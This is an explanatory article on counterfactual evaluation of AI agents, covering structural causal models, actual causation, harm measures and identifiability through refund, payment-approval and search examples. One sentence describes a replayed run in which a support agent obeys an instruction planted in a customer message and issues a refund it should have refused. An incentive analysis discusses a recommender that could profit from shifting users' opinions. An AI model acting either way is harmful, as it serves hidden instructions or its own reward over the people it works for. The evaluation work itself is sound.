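# Counterfactual evaluation of AI agents, and whether the outcome must depend on the agent's choice

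## What a counterfactual question about an agent asks

Counterfactual evaluation means judging a decision-maker by comparing what happened in a particular case with what would have happened in that same case if one thing had been different. The decision-maker may be a person, a formula that scores loan applicants, or an AI agent, which here means a language model that works through a task in steps, calling software tools and reading their output. The difference may be in an applicant's sex, a sentence in the agent's instructions, a single tool call, or the choice of agent. Testers use these comparisons to look for discrimination, to find the step where an agent's run went wrong, and to estimate whether another driver would have avoided a crash.

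Much of the mathematics comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who has worked since the 1990s on computing answers to counterfactual questions from a model of cause and effect. Every application raises the issue of whether such a question makes sense only when the outcome depends causally on the agent's choice, meaning that a different choice would have produced a different outcome. The alternative is that this dependence matters only for some of the conclusions people then draw, such as blame.

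### One refund, three questions

Suppose a customer-support agent handles refund claims and can look up an order before paying to see whether the goods arrived. On one claim, it skips the look-up and pays out $200. Among claims like this one, 10% are false, and a false claim succeeds only if the agent doesn't check it. The company owes the refund on a genuine claim anyway, so it loses money only when a claim is both false and unchecked.

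A reviewer might first want to know what usually happens when the agent skips the check. They can find out by averaging the losses on the unchecked claims in the logs. The result depends on when the agent skips. If it skips at random, 10% of the unchecked claims are false and the average loss is $20. If it checks the claims that look odd, so that only 2% of the unchecked ones are false, the average loss is $4. A manager who used that $4 to estimate the average loss per claim with no checks at all would underestimate it by a factor of five.

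The manager asks instead what would happen if the company imposed "no check" on every claim, whether or not it looked odd. The answer doesn't depend on the agent's habits. One claim in ten is false and each false claim costs $200, so the average cost is $20 per claim. An experiment could measure this directly by using a coin toss, rather than the agent's judgement, to decide whether to check each claim.

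Suppose the courier's records later show that the customer whose claim is under review had received the goods. The claim was false, and the company lost $200. If the agent had checked, the claim would have failed and the company would have lost nothing, so skipping the check cost $200 in this case. The $20 average is still correct for claims in general, but the reviewer now knows that this claim was false.

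*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) calls the three kinds of question associational, interventional and counterfactual, and matches them to seeing, doing and imagining. Strictly, a counterfactual question is about what would have happened in one observed case if a specified thing had been different, and the $20 figure does not answer such a question.

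The answers can differ in direction as well as in size. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with an invented drug. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease; the drug helps them and harms everybody else. Doctors prescribe it mainly on a symptom that only resistant patients show. In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks effective. Yet if a health official gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if the official gave it to no one, 40% would. The third question concerns the patients who went without the drug and died. About 2% of them would have lived if they had taken it. Of the untreated patients who survived, about 90% would have died with the drug. So the doctors were choosing well, but neither the recorded survival rates nor the official's experiment would show this on its own.

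### The model behind the answers

All of these numbers are computed from a structural causal model, which is a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its causes and of unobserved background factors. The background factors are the inputs that the model does not explain, including chance. Their values determine every other variable through the equations, so a probability distribution over the background factors represents all the uncertainty.

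The refund needs three equations:

- F = U₁, where F is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a genuine one, and U₁ equals 1 in 10% of claims.
- C = g(U₂), where C is 1 if the agent checks and 0 if it skips.
- L = 200 × F × (1 − C), the company's loss in dollars.

U₂ contains everything that influences the agent's choice, from the wording of the customer's message to the random draw that selects a language model's next word. The function g is the agent's policy, the rule that turns what it has seen into an action. If the agent is good at spotting odd claims, U₁ and U₂ are correlated.

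An intervention sets a variable to a value regardless of what would normally determine it. To impose "no check", the analyst replaces C = g(U₂) with C = 0 and leaves the other two equations unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(C = 0). The new equation doesn't contain U₂, so whether a claim is checked no longer depends on how it looks. The average is therefore $20, even for the agent whose own unchecked claims average $4.

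A dice game from Bareinboim and colleagues shows the same difference between observing a value and setting it, but more simply. Someone rolls two dice and records only their sum and their difference. An observer who sees a sum of 2 knows that both dice show a one, so the difference must be zero. If the record-keeper instead writes "2" as the sum whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is zero is still 1/6.

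For the question about a single case, Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, reads the words "had X been x" as an instruction to make the smallest change to the model that brings X = x about. The computation then has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Use what was visible in the case to update the probabilities of the background factors.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for the variable in question with the hypothetical value.
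3. **Prediction.** Recompute the outcome from the altered equations and the updated background factors.

Pearl also describes the three steps in terms of time. The first is to explain the past, the second is to change the course of history as little as possible, and the third is to predict the future from there.

In the refund case, the evidence is that the agent skipped the check (C = 0) and the company lost $200 (L = 200). The abduction step gives U₁ = 1 with certainty, because the loss equation can give 200 only if F = 1. The action step replaces C = g(U₂) with C = 1. The prediction step then gives L = 200 × 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

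The answer depends heavily on the first step. Suppose the courier's records are missing. The reviewer knows that the agent skipped the check and paid, but the payment isn't evidence either way, because an unchecked claim gets paid whether it is false or genuine. For the agent that skips at random, the probability that this claim was false stays at 10%, and the expected saving from a check is $20, just as in the interventional question. For the agent that skips selectively, the skip is evidence that the claim was genuine, so the probability falls to 2% and the expected saving to $4.

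*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) treats associational, interventional and counterfactual questions as runs of the same procedure. Without the action step, the procedure answers associational questions, and without the abduction step, it answers interventional ones.

The third question also requires more knowledge than the other two. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which extends causal models to several interacting agents, it requires knowing the deterministic relationships between the variables, while the first question needs only a joint probability distribution. This difficulty doesn't arise in the invented refund example because its loss equation is simple and known. If a check caught only nine false claims in ten, whether it would have caught this one would depend on another background factor, perhaps whether the courier had uploaded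 the delivery record by that afternoon. Without evidence about that factor, the reviewer could say only that the loss would have been $0 with probability 0.9 and $200 with probability 0.1. For some queries, no amount of data will give an exact answer. The answer is then not identifiable, meaning that it can't be computed from the available data and the stated causal assumptions.

Even experiments cannot directly measure some counterfactual quantities. Pearl's example is the share of patients who recovered under treatment and would not have recovered without it. No trial measures that share directly, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. With an agent, a tester can come closer by saving the state of a run and restarting it from there, but the restarted run may not have the same background factors. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction for non-specialists, illustrates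 this with a game of chance, where what would have happened depends on whether the second play gets "the same" die roll or a new one. The same question arises each time a language model draws a word at random.

### What a query has to state

The question "Would a check have helped?" is too vague to compute an answer. A usable query specifies four things: the case, the change, what stays fixed, and the outcome the tester wants to know. In the refund example, the case is this claim, with everything the reviewer has learned about it. The change is making the check instead of skipping it. The claim is still false, the amount is the same, and a check still exposes a false claim. The outcome is the company's loss.

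The answer depends on each part of the question. Widening the case to "claims of this sort" changes the answer from $200 to $20. Describing the change as "had the agent been more careful" makes it unclear what to compute, since a more careful agent might also have turned away genuine customers. The read-out matters too, because if the claim had been genuine, a check would have left the loss at $0 but still changed whether the agent followed a rule requiring a check.

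The facts that stay fixed are the part of a counterfactual question that people most often leave unstated, and changing them can change the answer. Pearl illustrates this with a well-known pair of sentences. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." The first keeps Kennedy's death as a fact, so there must have been another killer. The second removes Oswald's shot from history and leaves open whether Kennedy dies. A reviewer can confuse the two kinds of question without noticing. If the reviewer keeps the $200 loss as a fact while supposing that the agent checked, they will conclude that the check failed.

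The reviewer also has to choose what to hold fixed. Pearl's method keeps the background factors and replaces the equation for the agent's action, so the agent checks even though nothing in the case leads it to. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops the alternative, which keeps all the equations and changes the background factors. On that reading of "had the agent checked", the reviewer asks what would have led it to check, and for the selective agent the likely answer is an odder-looking message. Both readings are coherent, but they can give different answers. The first is standard for judging an action. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026), for instance, explicitly adopts it for edits to an agent's reasoning, changing only the equation for the action and keeping the other functions and the background factors.

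### Four things a tester can change

The change is the most useful of the four parts for sorting the tests that people run in practice.

Some testers change an attribute of the person a decision is about. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction about someone as fair if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different demographic group. Others change the situation in which the agent acts. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses versions of the same office-style task that differ in how risky the task looks and whether the agent has permission to do it. A developer looking for the cause of a failure will want to change one action. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this with recorded runs, including one in which a support agent obeys an instruction planted in a customer's message and issues a refund it should have refused.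 The largest change is to replace the agent itself. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reconstructs fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulates each one with the company's self-driving system in place of a human driver.

| What changes | The case | What stays fixed | What the tester reads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's attribute (Kusner and colleagues) | One person's recorded data | The background factors and whatever the attribute does not affect | The prediction about that person |
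| The agent's situation (Yang and colleagues) | One task and its variants | The topic, the tools and the basic workflow | Whether the agent completes permitted work and avoids forbidden actions |
| One action (Shah) | One recorded run | The steps before the change, and the agent's policy | How often the bad outcome occurs |
| The whole agent (Waymo) | One reconstructed crash | The rest of the reconstructed scene | Whether the crash still happens, and how severe it is |

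These tests answer different kinds of questions, though several are described as counterfactual. Kusner and colleagues follow Pearl's three steps exactly, starting from one person's data. The Waymo engineers' reconstruction from crash records is effectively an abduction step, though they don't call it one. Shah keeps the recorded steps before the change, then runs the model many times from that point with fresh random draws. This produces a spread of outcomes rather than the one outcome that this run would have had. The *AgentBoundary* tests have no earlier run to explain. The agent attempts each version of the task from the beginning, so the comparison answers the interventional question of what an agent does when a tester imposes a situation on it.

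## Whether the outcome has to depend on the agent's choice

Suppose instead that the courier's records had shown that the parcel never arrived, so the refund claim was genuine, and that the agent had still skipped the check. With F = 0, the loss equation gives 200 × 0 × (1 − C), which is zero whether C is 0 or 1, so the company would have lost nothing whether or not the agent checked.

So the reviewer has a full answer to a counterfactual query about a choice that made no difference. People who doubt that such a query makes sense are usually treating three separate statements as one: that the query has an answer, that the answer differs from what happened, and that the conclusion someone wants to draw requires a difference. For the genuine refund claim, the query has an answer, and the answer matches what happened. The conclusion "Skipping the check cost us $200" requires a difference, so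 it is false in this case.

### When the answer is "the same outcome"

Pearl's three steps don't require the agent's choice to affect the outcome. If the outcome's equation doesn't involve the action, even indirectly, the prediction step returns the outcome's original value. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact in a proof. There, X_d(ε) is the value X would take if the decision were d and the background factors had the values ε. If a causal diagram has no directed path from the decision to X, then X_d(ε) = X(ε) for every d and every ε.

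Sometimes there is no causal path from the agent's choice to the outcome. A check on Friday, for example, cannot affect whether the parcel arrived on Tuesday. In other cases there is a path, but the choice makes no difference this time, as when the claim is genuine. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, draw an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second under at least one setting of all the other variables. There is therefore an arrow from the check to the loss, because the check affects the loss whenever the claim is false. A reviewer who finds no path can conclude that the outcome would have been the same whatever the agent chose, but finding a path shows only that it might have been different.

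Queries whose correct answer is "the same outcome" are also useful for testing a replay tool. If the tool reports that a check on Friday would have changed a delivery on the Tuesday before, it has a fault. Some measures also need "the same outcome" as their zero point. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without an action, given that both occurred. A value of 0 means the outcome would have happened regardless, and a value of 1 means it would not have happened without the action. If the query had an answer only when the outcome depended on the choice, the value could never be 0.

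The discussion so far concerns whether the outcome depends on a particular act. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already responded to a forecast of the agent's choice, so the outcome may depend on the agent's policy without depending on the act.

### Which comes first, the counterfactual or the dependence

Under the philosopher David Lewis's classic definition, causal dependence cannot be established before asking what would have happened, because *Causation* (Lewis, 1973) defines dependence in terms of counterfactuals. Lewis compares possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have been, by their overall similarity to the actual world. "If A were true, C would be true" holds if some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but without C.

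He then builds dependence out of two such statements. Whether an event e occurs depends causally on whether an event c occurs if:

- e would have occurred if c had occurred, and
- e would not have occurred if c had not occurred.

When c and e both actually happened, the statement "if c had occurred, e would have occurred" is automatically true, because no world is more similar to ours than our own. So e depends on c only if e would not have occurred without c.

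In the false refund case, the loss depends on the skipped check if the company would have kept its money had the agent checked. We can establish that dependence only by evaluating this counterfactual, so it would be circular to say that the counterfactual makes no sense until someone has shown dependence.

Lewis calls the opposite case counterfactual independence. A fact is counterfactually independent of a set of alternatives if it would hold whichever of them were true. "The company would have lost nothing either way" asserts two counterfactuals, one about checking and one about skipping the check, and both are true for the genuine claim. Under Lewis's rule, if no possible world makes A true, every counterfactual that begins "if A" is trivially true. That exception doesn't apply here, because it is possible for an agent to check an order.

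A structural causal model reverses this order. It starts with equations that specify what every variable would do under any intervention, and the analyst derives both the counterfactual and the dependence from them. On this view, a reviewer could require a path from choice to outcome without circularity, because they can inspect the diagram before evaluating any counterfactual. The requirement would still achieve nothing, because the equations give an answer even when there is no path.

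The two approaches often agree in practice. Lewis asks whether the air pressure would have been higher if a barometer's reading had been higher. He thinks it sounds better to say that the barometer would have been wrong, since a faulty instrument is a smaller departure from the actual world than different weather. An analyst with a structural model gets the same result, because setting the reading by intervention doesn't change the equation for the pressure. The approaches differ more in where they leave room for judgement. Lewis accepts that similarity between worlds is vague and that this makes causation vague too. A structural model is more precise, but people can disagree about which equations to write.

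### Conclusions that need a difference

Credit, blame and rankings by outcome do require the outcome to depend in some way on the agent's choice. A company can credit a check with saving $200 only if it would have lost the money without the check. If the company compares two agents on a hundred genuine claims, and one checks every claim while the other checks none, both have a loss of zero. A ranking by loss can't separate them, even though the agent that never checks would lose $200 on every false claim. For the same reason, crashes that no driver could have avoided can't be used to judge drivers. The company could still compare the agents by whether they followed its checking rule, because that depends on what they did.

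Fairness tests examine a different link, from the protected attribute to the decision. Suppose a lender's model rejects a woman's application but would have approved it if she had been a man. She has already withdrawn the application, so the decision changes nothing for her. The decision still fails counterfactual fairness, which concerns only the decision itself.

Everitt and colleagues ask when an agent's objective encourages this kind of unfairness. They use causal influence diagrams, causal diagrams with special nodes for the agent's decision and the utility it tries to maximise. A policy responds to a variable if intervening on the variable would change the decision under some setting of the background factors. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, which means that an agent that ignored the variable would do worse than it could.

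Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this invented cohort, race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the student's education, which affects later grades. Gender has no effect on grades. An accurate predictor must use the school, so its predictions respond to race through the school even though race is not an input. It does not need to use gender.

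Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a model with a single decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. The university's set-up can therefore encourage unfairness by race, but not by gender. If the university withholds the high school from the predictor, there is no incentive to respond to race either.

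The theorem doesn't replace testing the policy itself. Gender is one of the predictor's inputs, so a badly trained predictor might use it even with no incentive to. The theorem also requires knowing the causal diagram, and it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. *Agent Incentives* covers the choice of a whole policy for a task with many steps, if the analyst treats that choice as the single decision. But as *Reasoning about Causality in Games* noted in 2023, existing work had not gone beyond one agent making one decision, so it did not directly cover two agents that share a task.

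If an agent's decision can't affect the utility, every policy is optimal, including one that ignores all its inputs, so no variable has a response incentive. The agent's policy can still be unfair, as with the withdrawn loan application. Whether the outcome depends on the decision therefore bears on why an agent would discriminate, but an evaluator can establish that it did discriminate without that dependence.

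Instrumental control incentives concern influence in the other direction, from the decision to the world. Everitt and colleagues' example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on. To test for an incentive to control the opinions, the analyst sets them to what they would be after some other post, but keeps the original post everywhere else in the model. If expected clicks change under every optimal policy, the incentive exists. A diagram allows for such an incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility.

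Here the definition itself requires the outcome to depend on the agent's choice. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition for including events that an agent can't feasibly bring about. For example, the recommender would benefit from setting the user's original opinions but can't, because they were formed before it chose a post. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions.

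### Two approvals and a backup

Blame needs some kind of dependence, but an agent can be responsible for an outcome even if its choice alone made no difference. Suppose two agents review payments and either can release a transfer by approving it, so the transfer T equals 1 if either approval, A₁ or A₂, equals 1. Both approve a transfer to a fraudster at the same moment. Had one agent refused, the other's approval would still have released the money. If agents that made no difference bore no responsibility, neither would be responsible for this transfer, and a company could make all its agents blameless by adding a redundant approver to every payment.

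Both counterfactuals are correct, but the conclusion about responsibility doesn't follow from them. Each counterfactual changes only one approval, and the transfer would not have happened if both agents had refused.

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation that deals with such cases. It says what it takes for one event to have caused another on a particular occasion. According to *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024), the two published versions together in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern proposed a third alone in 2015. In this modified version, as Beckers and colleagues present it, an event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

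1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if the event had been different and some chosen set of other variables, possibly none, had kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

If the chosen set is empty, condition 2 is ordinary causal dependence, or "but-for" causation.

Setting A₁ to 0 leaves T at 1, even with A₂ held at its actual value of 1, so one approval is not a cause by itself. Setting both approvals to 0 prevents the transfer, so the pair is a cause and each approval is part of a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which introduced the third version, accepts that what people ordinarily call causes will often be parts of causes under its definition. It also proves that any part of a cause under the third version is a full cause under the first two, so all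 three versions give both agents' approvals a causal role.

Next, suppose one agent releases the transfer while a backup agent stands ready to release it if the first does not. Without the first agent's action, the backup would have sent the money anyway. But the backup did not actually act. If the reviewer holds that fact fixed and removes the first agent's action, there is no transfer, so the first agent's action is a cause.

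The order of events can also matter. Suppose the log shows that one approval arrived a second before the other and released the money. The model then needs variables for which approval released it: R₁ = A₁, while R₂ equals 1 only if A₂ = 1 and R₁ = 0. If the reviewer holds R₂ at its actual value of 0 and removes the earlier approval, there is no transfer, so the earlier approval is a cause by itself. The later approval is not part of any cause, because condition 3 excludes any larger event that adds it to a sufficient cause.

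| The act | Would the transfer have gone ahead without it? | Verdict under the modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| One of two simultaneous approvals | Yes | Part of a cause |
| The earlier of two approvals | Yes | A cause |
| The later of two approvals | Yes | Neither a cause nor part of one |
| A release with a backup standing by | Yes | A cause |

The agent that approved second acted exactly as it would have in a tie. A reviewer judging its conduct has good reason to treat the two cases alike, even though the causal verdicts differ.

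Lewis's 1973 theory handles some backups differently, by counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependences connects them, even if the last event doesn't depend on the first. Suppose the first agent's decision produces a payment order, and the backup stands down as soon as it sees the decision. If the order had gone missing, the backup would already have stood down and no money would have moved. The transfer depends on the order, and the order depends on the decision, so the decision is a cause of the transfer.

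But if the backup watches the ledger instead, it would pay if the order were missing, and the chain breaks (assuming the backup's payment would count as the same event). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about the theory's treatment of cases like this led Lewis to a "fairly radical revision". In 1973, he set aside ties such as the simultaneous approvals because he had no firm intuitions about them.

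The Halpern–Pearl definition has also needed repairs. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, describes a "serious defect" in it. Mark Hopkins and Pearl had already found a counterexample showing that the original version let a reviewer use too wide a range of hypothetical settings, and the 2005 version added a restriction. Halpern concluded that structural equations alone don't determine what caused what, and he added a theory of defaults, meaning what normally happens. According to the 2015 paper, there is no known way to argue convincingly that any one definition is right, and the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

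Establishing which agents caused an outcome also does not determine how much blame each one deserves. Methods such as the Shapley value can divide credit among several contributors, but someone must first decide which differences in outcome count.

### Harm and the choice of baseline

Definitions of harm face the same problem with backups. Richens and colleagues start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Since "without it" could mean many things, the analyst has to name a default action for comparison. The harm is then

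h = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual)) | what happened],

where U is the person's utility. The maximum means that cases in which the default would have been worse count as zero instead of cancelling out the harms.

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment has the same survival rate, but it cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction.

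With "no treatment" as the default and survival as the utility, the first treatment has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. The second has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because half of the allergic patients would have recovered without treatment. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both treatments, which equals the rise in survival from 50% to 80%.

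An agent can use this measure to choose between actions. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant manages an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it for $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to the return. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. It treats market swings that would have happened anyway as its own doing. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, ignores those swings and makes the trade if the penalty is large enough.

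With a backup in place, however, this basic measure assigns no harm to the agent that released the fraudulent transfer, because the victim would have lost the money anyway. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by using the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. They also replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being the person could reasonably expect. An act harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if doing it rather than some alternative was an actual cause of their getting this outcome rather than a better one. The harm is strict if that alternative would not in fact have led to a worse outcome.

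They apply this to an autonomous car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. If the car alerted its driver, Bob, he would have 10 seconds to take over, which is too long. The car instead steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the collision would have. Bob's utility is 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the fence and 0 for the collision.

If the analyst holds fixed that the collision didn't happen and removes the swerve, Bob is unhurt. So if the default utility is that of "no injury", the swerve harmed him. But the harm isn't strict, because without the swerve his utility would actually have been 0. Bob replies that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding an alert to the alternatives makes the harm strict.

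The measure from *Counterfactual harm* gives different figures for this case. Compared with doing nothing, the swerve caused no harm, because 0.5 is better than 0. Compared with alerting Bob, and assuming he is right, it caused a harm of 0.5.

Richens and colleagues object that an agent can be an actual cause of a bad outcome without doing harm. They imagine an officer who could swim out to try to save a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier, who would have died whatever the officer did.

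But if the analyst holds fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire and imagines that the officer swam out, the second sharpshooter has no reason to fire either, and the soldier lives. The officer's inaction is therefore an actual cause of the death, and it harmed the soldier under Beckers and colleagues' definition. It even meets their condition for strict harm, because a rescue attempt would have ended no worse.

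This is a strong objection, because the reasoning is the same as in the backup case. There, the reviewer held fixed the fact that the backup hadn't paid, although it would have paid if the first agent had refused. Holding a fact fixed in this way gives a plausible verdict on the agent but an implausible one on the officer.

Richens and colleagues prefer to let the analyst choose which causal paths to include. In the fraudulent transfer case, an analyst who leaves out the backup's reaction finds that the first agent directly caused the whole loss. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom to tailor the result.

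A pair of cases in *Counterfactual harm* is the strongest evidence that some freedom is unavoidable. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob, killing him painlessly, which prevents Eve from torturing him to death. Most people would say that the theft harmed Bob, while many would deny that the shooting did. But the two cases have the same equations and the same ranking of outcomes, so a formula that used nothing else would have to treat them alike. Richens and colleagues separate them by choosing different paths, and Beckers and colleagues could do so by choosing different default utilities.

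The baseline needs a similar choice. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient, who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor followed them, the prescription is compared with itself, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and need not be the approved action. Here the natural comparison is with no treatment, which shows harm. Default utilities also vary with context. A waiter who gets no tip has a stronger claim to have been harmed in the United States, where waiters count on tips, than in countries where nobody expects one.

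The false refund claim shows how much the measured harm can depend on what the agent's decision is compared with. The decision not to check the order cost the company $200 compared with checking it, but caused no harm compared with paying every claim unchecked, a policy the company might have used before it had the agent.

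## When the question has an answer and when data can supply it

The reviewer could work out what a check would have saved because the refund example came with its equations. Someone testing a real agent has logs, perhaps some experiments, and at best a rough idea of the equations. The query may not be well defined, meaning that even a complete set of equations wouldn't give it exactly one answer. Or it may be well defined but not identifiable, meaning that it has an answer the tester can't compute. More data never solves the first problem and often doesn't solve the second.

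### Four conditions for a well-defined query

The change has to be specific enough that different ways of making it would lead to the same outcome. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argue that many studies of obesity and mortality don't meet this condition. The studies are meant to show whether people would have lived longer with a lower body mass index. But people can lose weight through diet, exercise or surgery, and methods that lead to the same weight may lead to different lifespans.

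Pearl replies in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* that obesity can have a well-defined effect even if nobody specifies how to change it. On his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2015), he attributes the objection to confusing the supposition "had A been true" with a practical step that would make A true, which may have side effects.

Pearl is right about the mathematics. If the equation for mortality takes weight as an input, setting the weight gives a definite result. But if lifespan among people of the same weight depends on how they reached it, the equation leaves out a cause. The same disagreement recurs over race. For an agent, "had it not searched the web" could mean that the tester removes the search tool, blocks the call with an error message, or deletes the call from the record. If the agent behaves differently in the three cases, the tester has to specify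 which one the query means.

The equations also need a unique solution. They always have one if the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones and on background factors. A model with loops may have several solutions or none. Suppose each of two agents approves a payment exactly when the other does, so A₁ = A₂ and A₂ = A₁. The equations hold whether both approve or neither does, so they don't determine whether the payment would have gone out. If the second agent instead does the opposite of the first, no solution exists. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) gives conditions under which models with loops have a unique solution. With agents, the loop often disappears once the tester gives each message its own variable, because a reply can depend only on earlier messages.

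The observed case must be possible under the model. Suppose a log shows that the refund agent checked a claim and the company still lost $200. The loss equation gives a loss of zero whenever C = 1, so no values of the background factors fit the case, and the abduction step would have to divide by zero. Tikka (2022), in *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid*, calls such a query undefined. He distinguishes it from an inconsistent query, which requires one variable to have two values at once and has probability zero. An undefined query shows that either the log or the model is wrong.

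Finally, changing one case must not alter the outcome of another. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists this condition, called no interference, among the standard assumptions of the potential-outcomes framework, the main alternative to structural models. The assumption would fail if the refund agent had a daily limit on look-ups, because checking one claim could leave a later one unchecked. The reviewer can fix the query by treating the whole day as one case and stating what happens to the other claims.

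None of these conditions requires the outcome to depend on the agent's choice.

### Two models that no experiment on the action can separate

Suppose an agent answers factual questions and can search the web first. Let X = 1 if it searches and Y = 1 if its answer is wrong. A tester tosses a coin to decide whether the agent searches, and finds that half the answers are wrong with or without a search. At least two models fit this result. In both, U is a background factor that equals 0 or 1 with equal probability and is independent of the coin toss.

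- **Y = U.** Half the questions are too hard for the agent and the other half are easy. Searching makes no difference.
- **Y = X xor U**, which equals 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1. When U = 0, the web pages are misleading and the agent is wrong only if it searches. When U = 1, the question is about recent events and the agent is wrong only if it doesn't search.

| U | Y = U, no search | Y = U, search | Y = X xor U, no search | Y = X xor U, search |
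|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Suppose that in one run the agent searched and gave a wrong answer. If Y = U, then U = 1, so the agent would also have been wrong without searching. If Y = X xor U, then U = 0, so the agent would have been right without searching.

A larger experiment wouldn't help, because it measures the share of wrong answers in each column of the table, and that share is the same in every column. The query is about how two columns pair up within a row, but the tester never sees both outcomes for the same run. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes Pearl's three kinds of question in these terms, distinguishing separate distributions of outcomes from their joint distribution.

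A causal diagram does not settle the matter, even though only the second model needs an arrow from X to Y. Suppose searching matters for a fraction q of questions, as in the second model, and makes no difference for the rest. The chance that the agent would have been right without searching is then q. Every value of q fits the experiment, and every value above zero gives the same diagram. This meets Makhlouf and colleagues' test for non-identifiability, in which two models share a diagram and all the available data but give different answers to the query.

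The two models differ on whether the outcome depended causally on the agent's choice. Searching has an average effect of zero in both, but under Y = X xor U it changes the result of every run. A tester who finds no average effect therefore can't conclude that the choice made no difference in a particular run.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues introduce their causal hierarchy theorem with a nearly identical pair of models, about a patient who took a treatment and died. The theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, observations are not enough to answer every interventional question, and experiments are not enough to answer every counterfactual one. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

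For the step from experiments to counterfactuals, the proof starts with any model in which at least some variables have a non-trivial probabilistic relationship. It takes two settings of the background factors that lead to different outcomes and swaps those outcomes with a small probability. If done correctly, the swap produces a second model that matches the first in every possible experiment but gives a different answer to some counterfactual query.

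There are exceptions, such as a model in which X is a fair coin and Y = X. Experiments would show that Y always equals X, so no hidden factor can change how Y responds to X. The refund example is similar if the reviewer can see which claims are false, because the kind of claim and the choice about checking it then determine the loss. A lot of ordinary software is also deterministic. The theorem is about the space of all possible models, so it doesn't show that exceptions are rare among systems that engineers build. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that the three layers coincide for language models under certain restrictions, though how to handle sampling noise is a separate problem.

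In general, the tester cannot use statistics to check whether they have one of the exceptions. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that any assumption strong enough to justify counterfactual conclusions from experiments in general cannot be verified statistically, even if the tester knows the order in which the variables occur. The tester needs other grounds for such an assumption, such as having read a tool's code.

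### Using equations or a diagram

A tester who has the full equations and the distribution of the background factors can run Pearl's three steps directly. *Simulating counterfactuals* (Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola, 2023) proposes a fallback for fairness tests, where the relevant quantities are often not identifiable. The tester tries several reasonable models, and if a decision rule is unfair under any of them, it isn't fair in general.

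Some counterfactual queries can be answered with a causal diagram and data. In one of Tikka's examples, education affects work experience, both affect whether a company hires an applicant, and no hidden factor affects more than one of the three. The query asks how likely the company would have been to hire an applicant without a degree if they had one, given that they would then have had five years' experience. The answer is the hiring rate among applicants with a degree and five years' experience. The applicant's actual lack of a degree gives no further information, because nothing links it to the hiring decision once education and experience are set.

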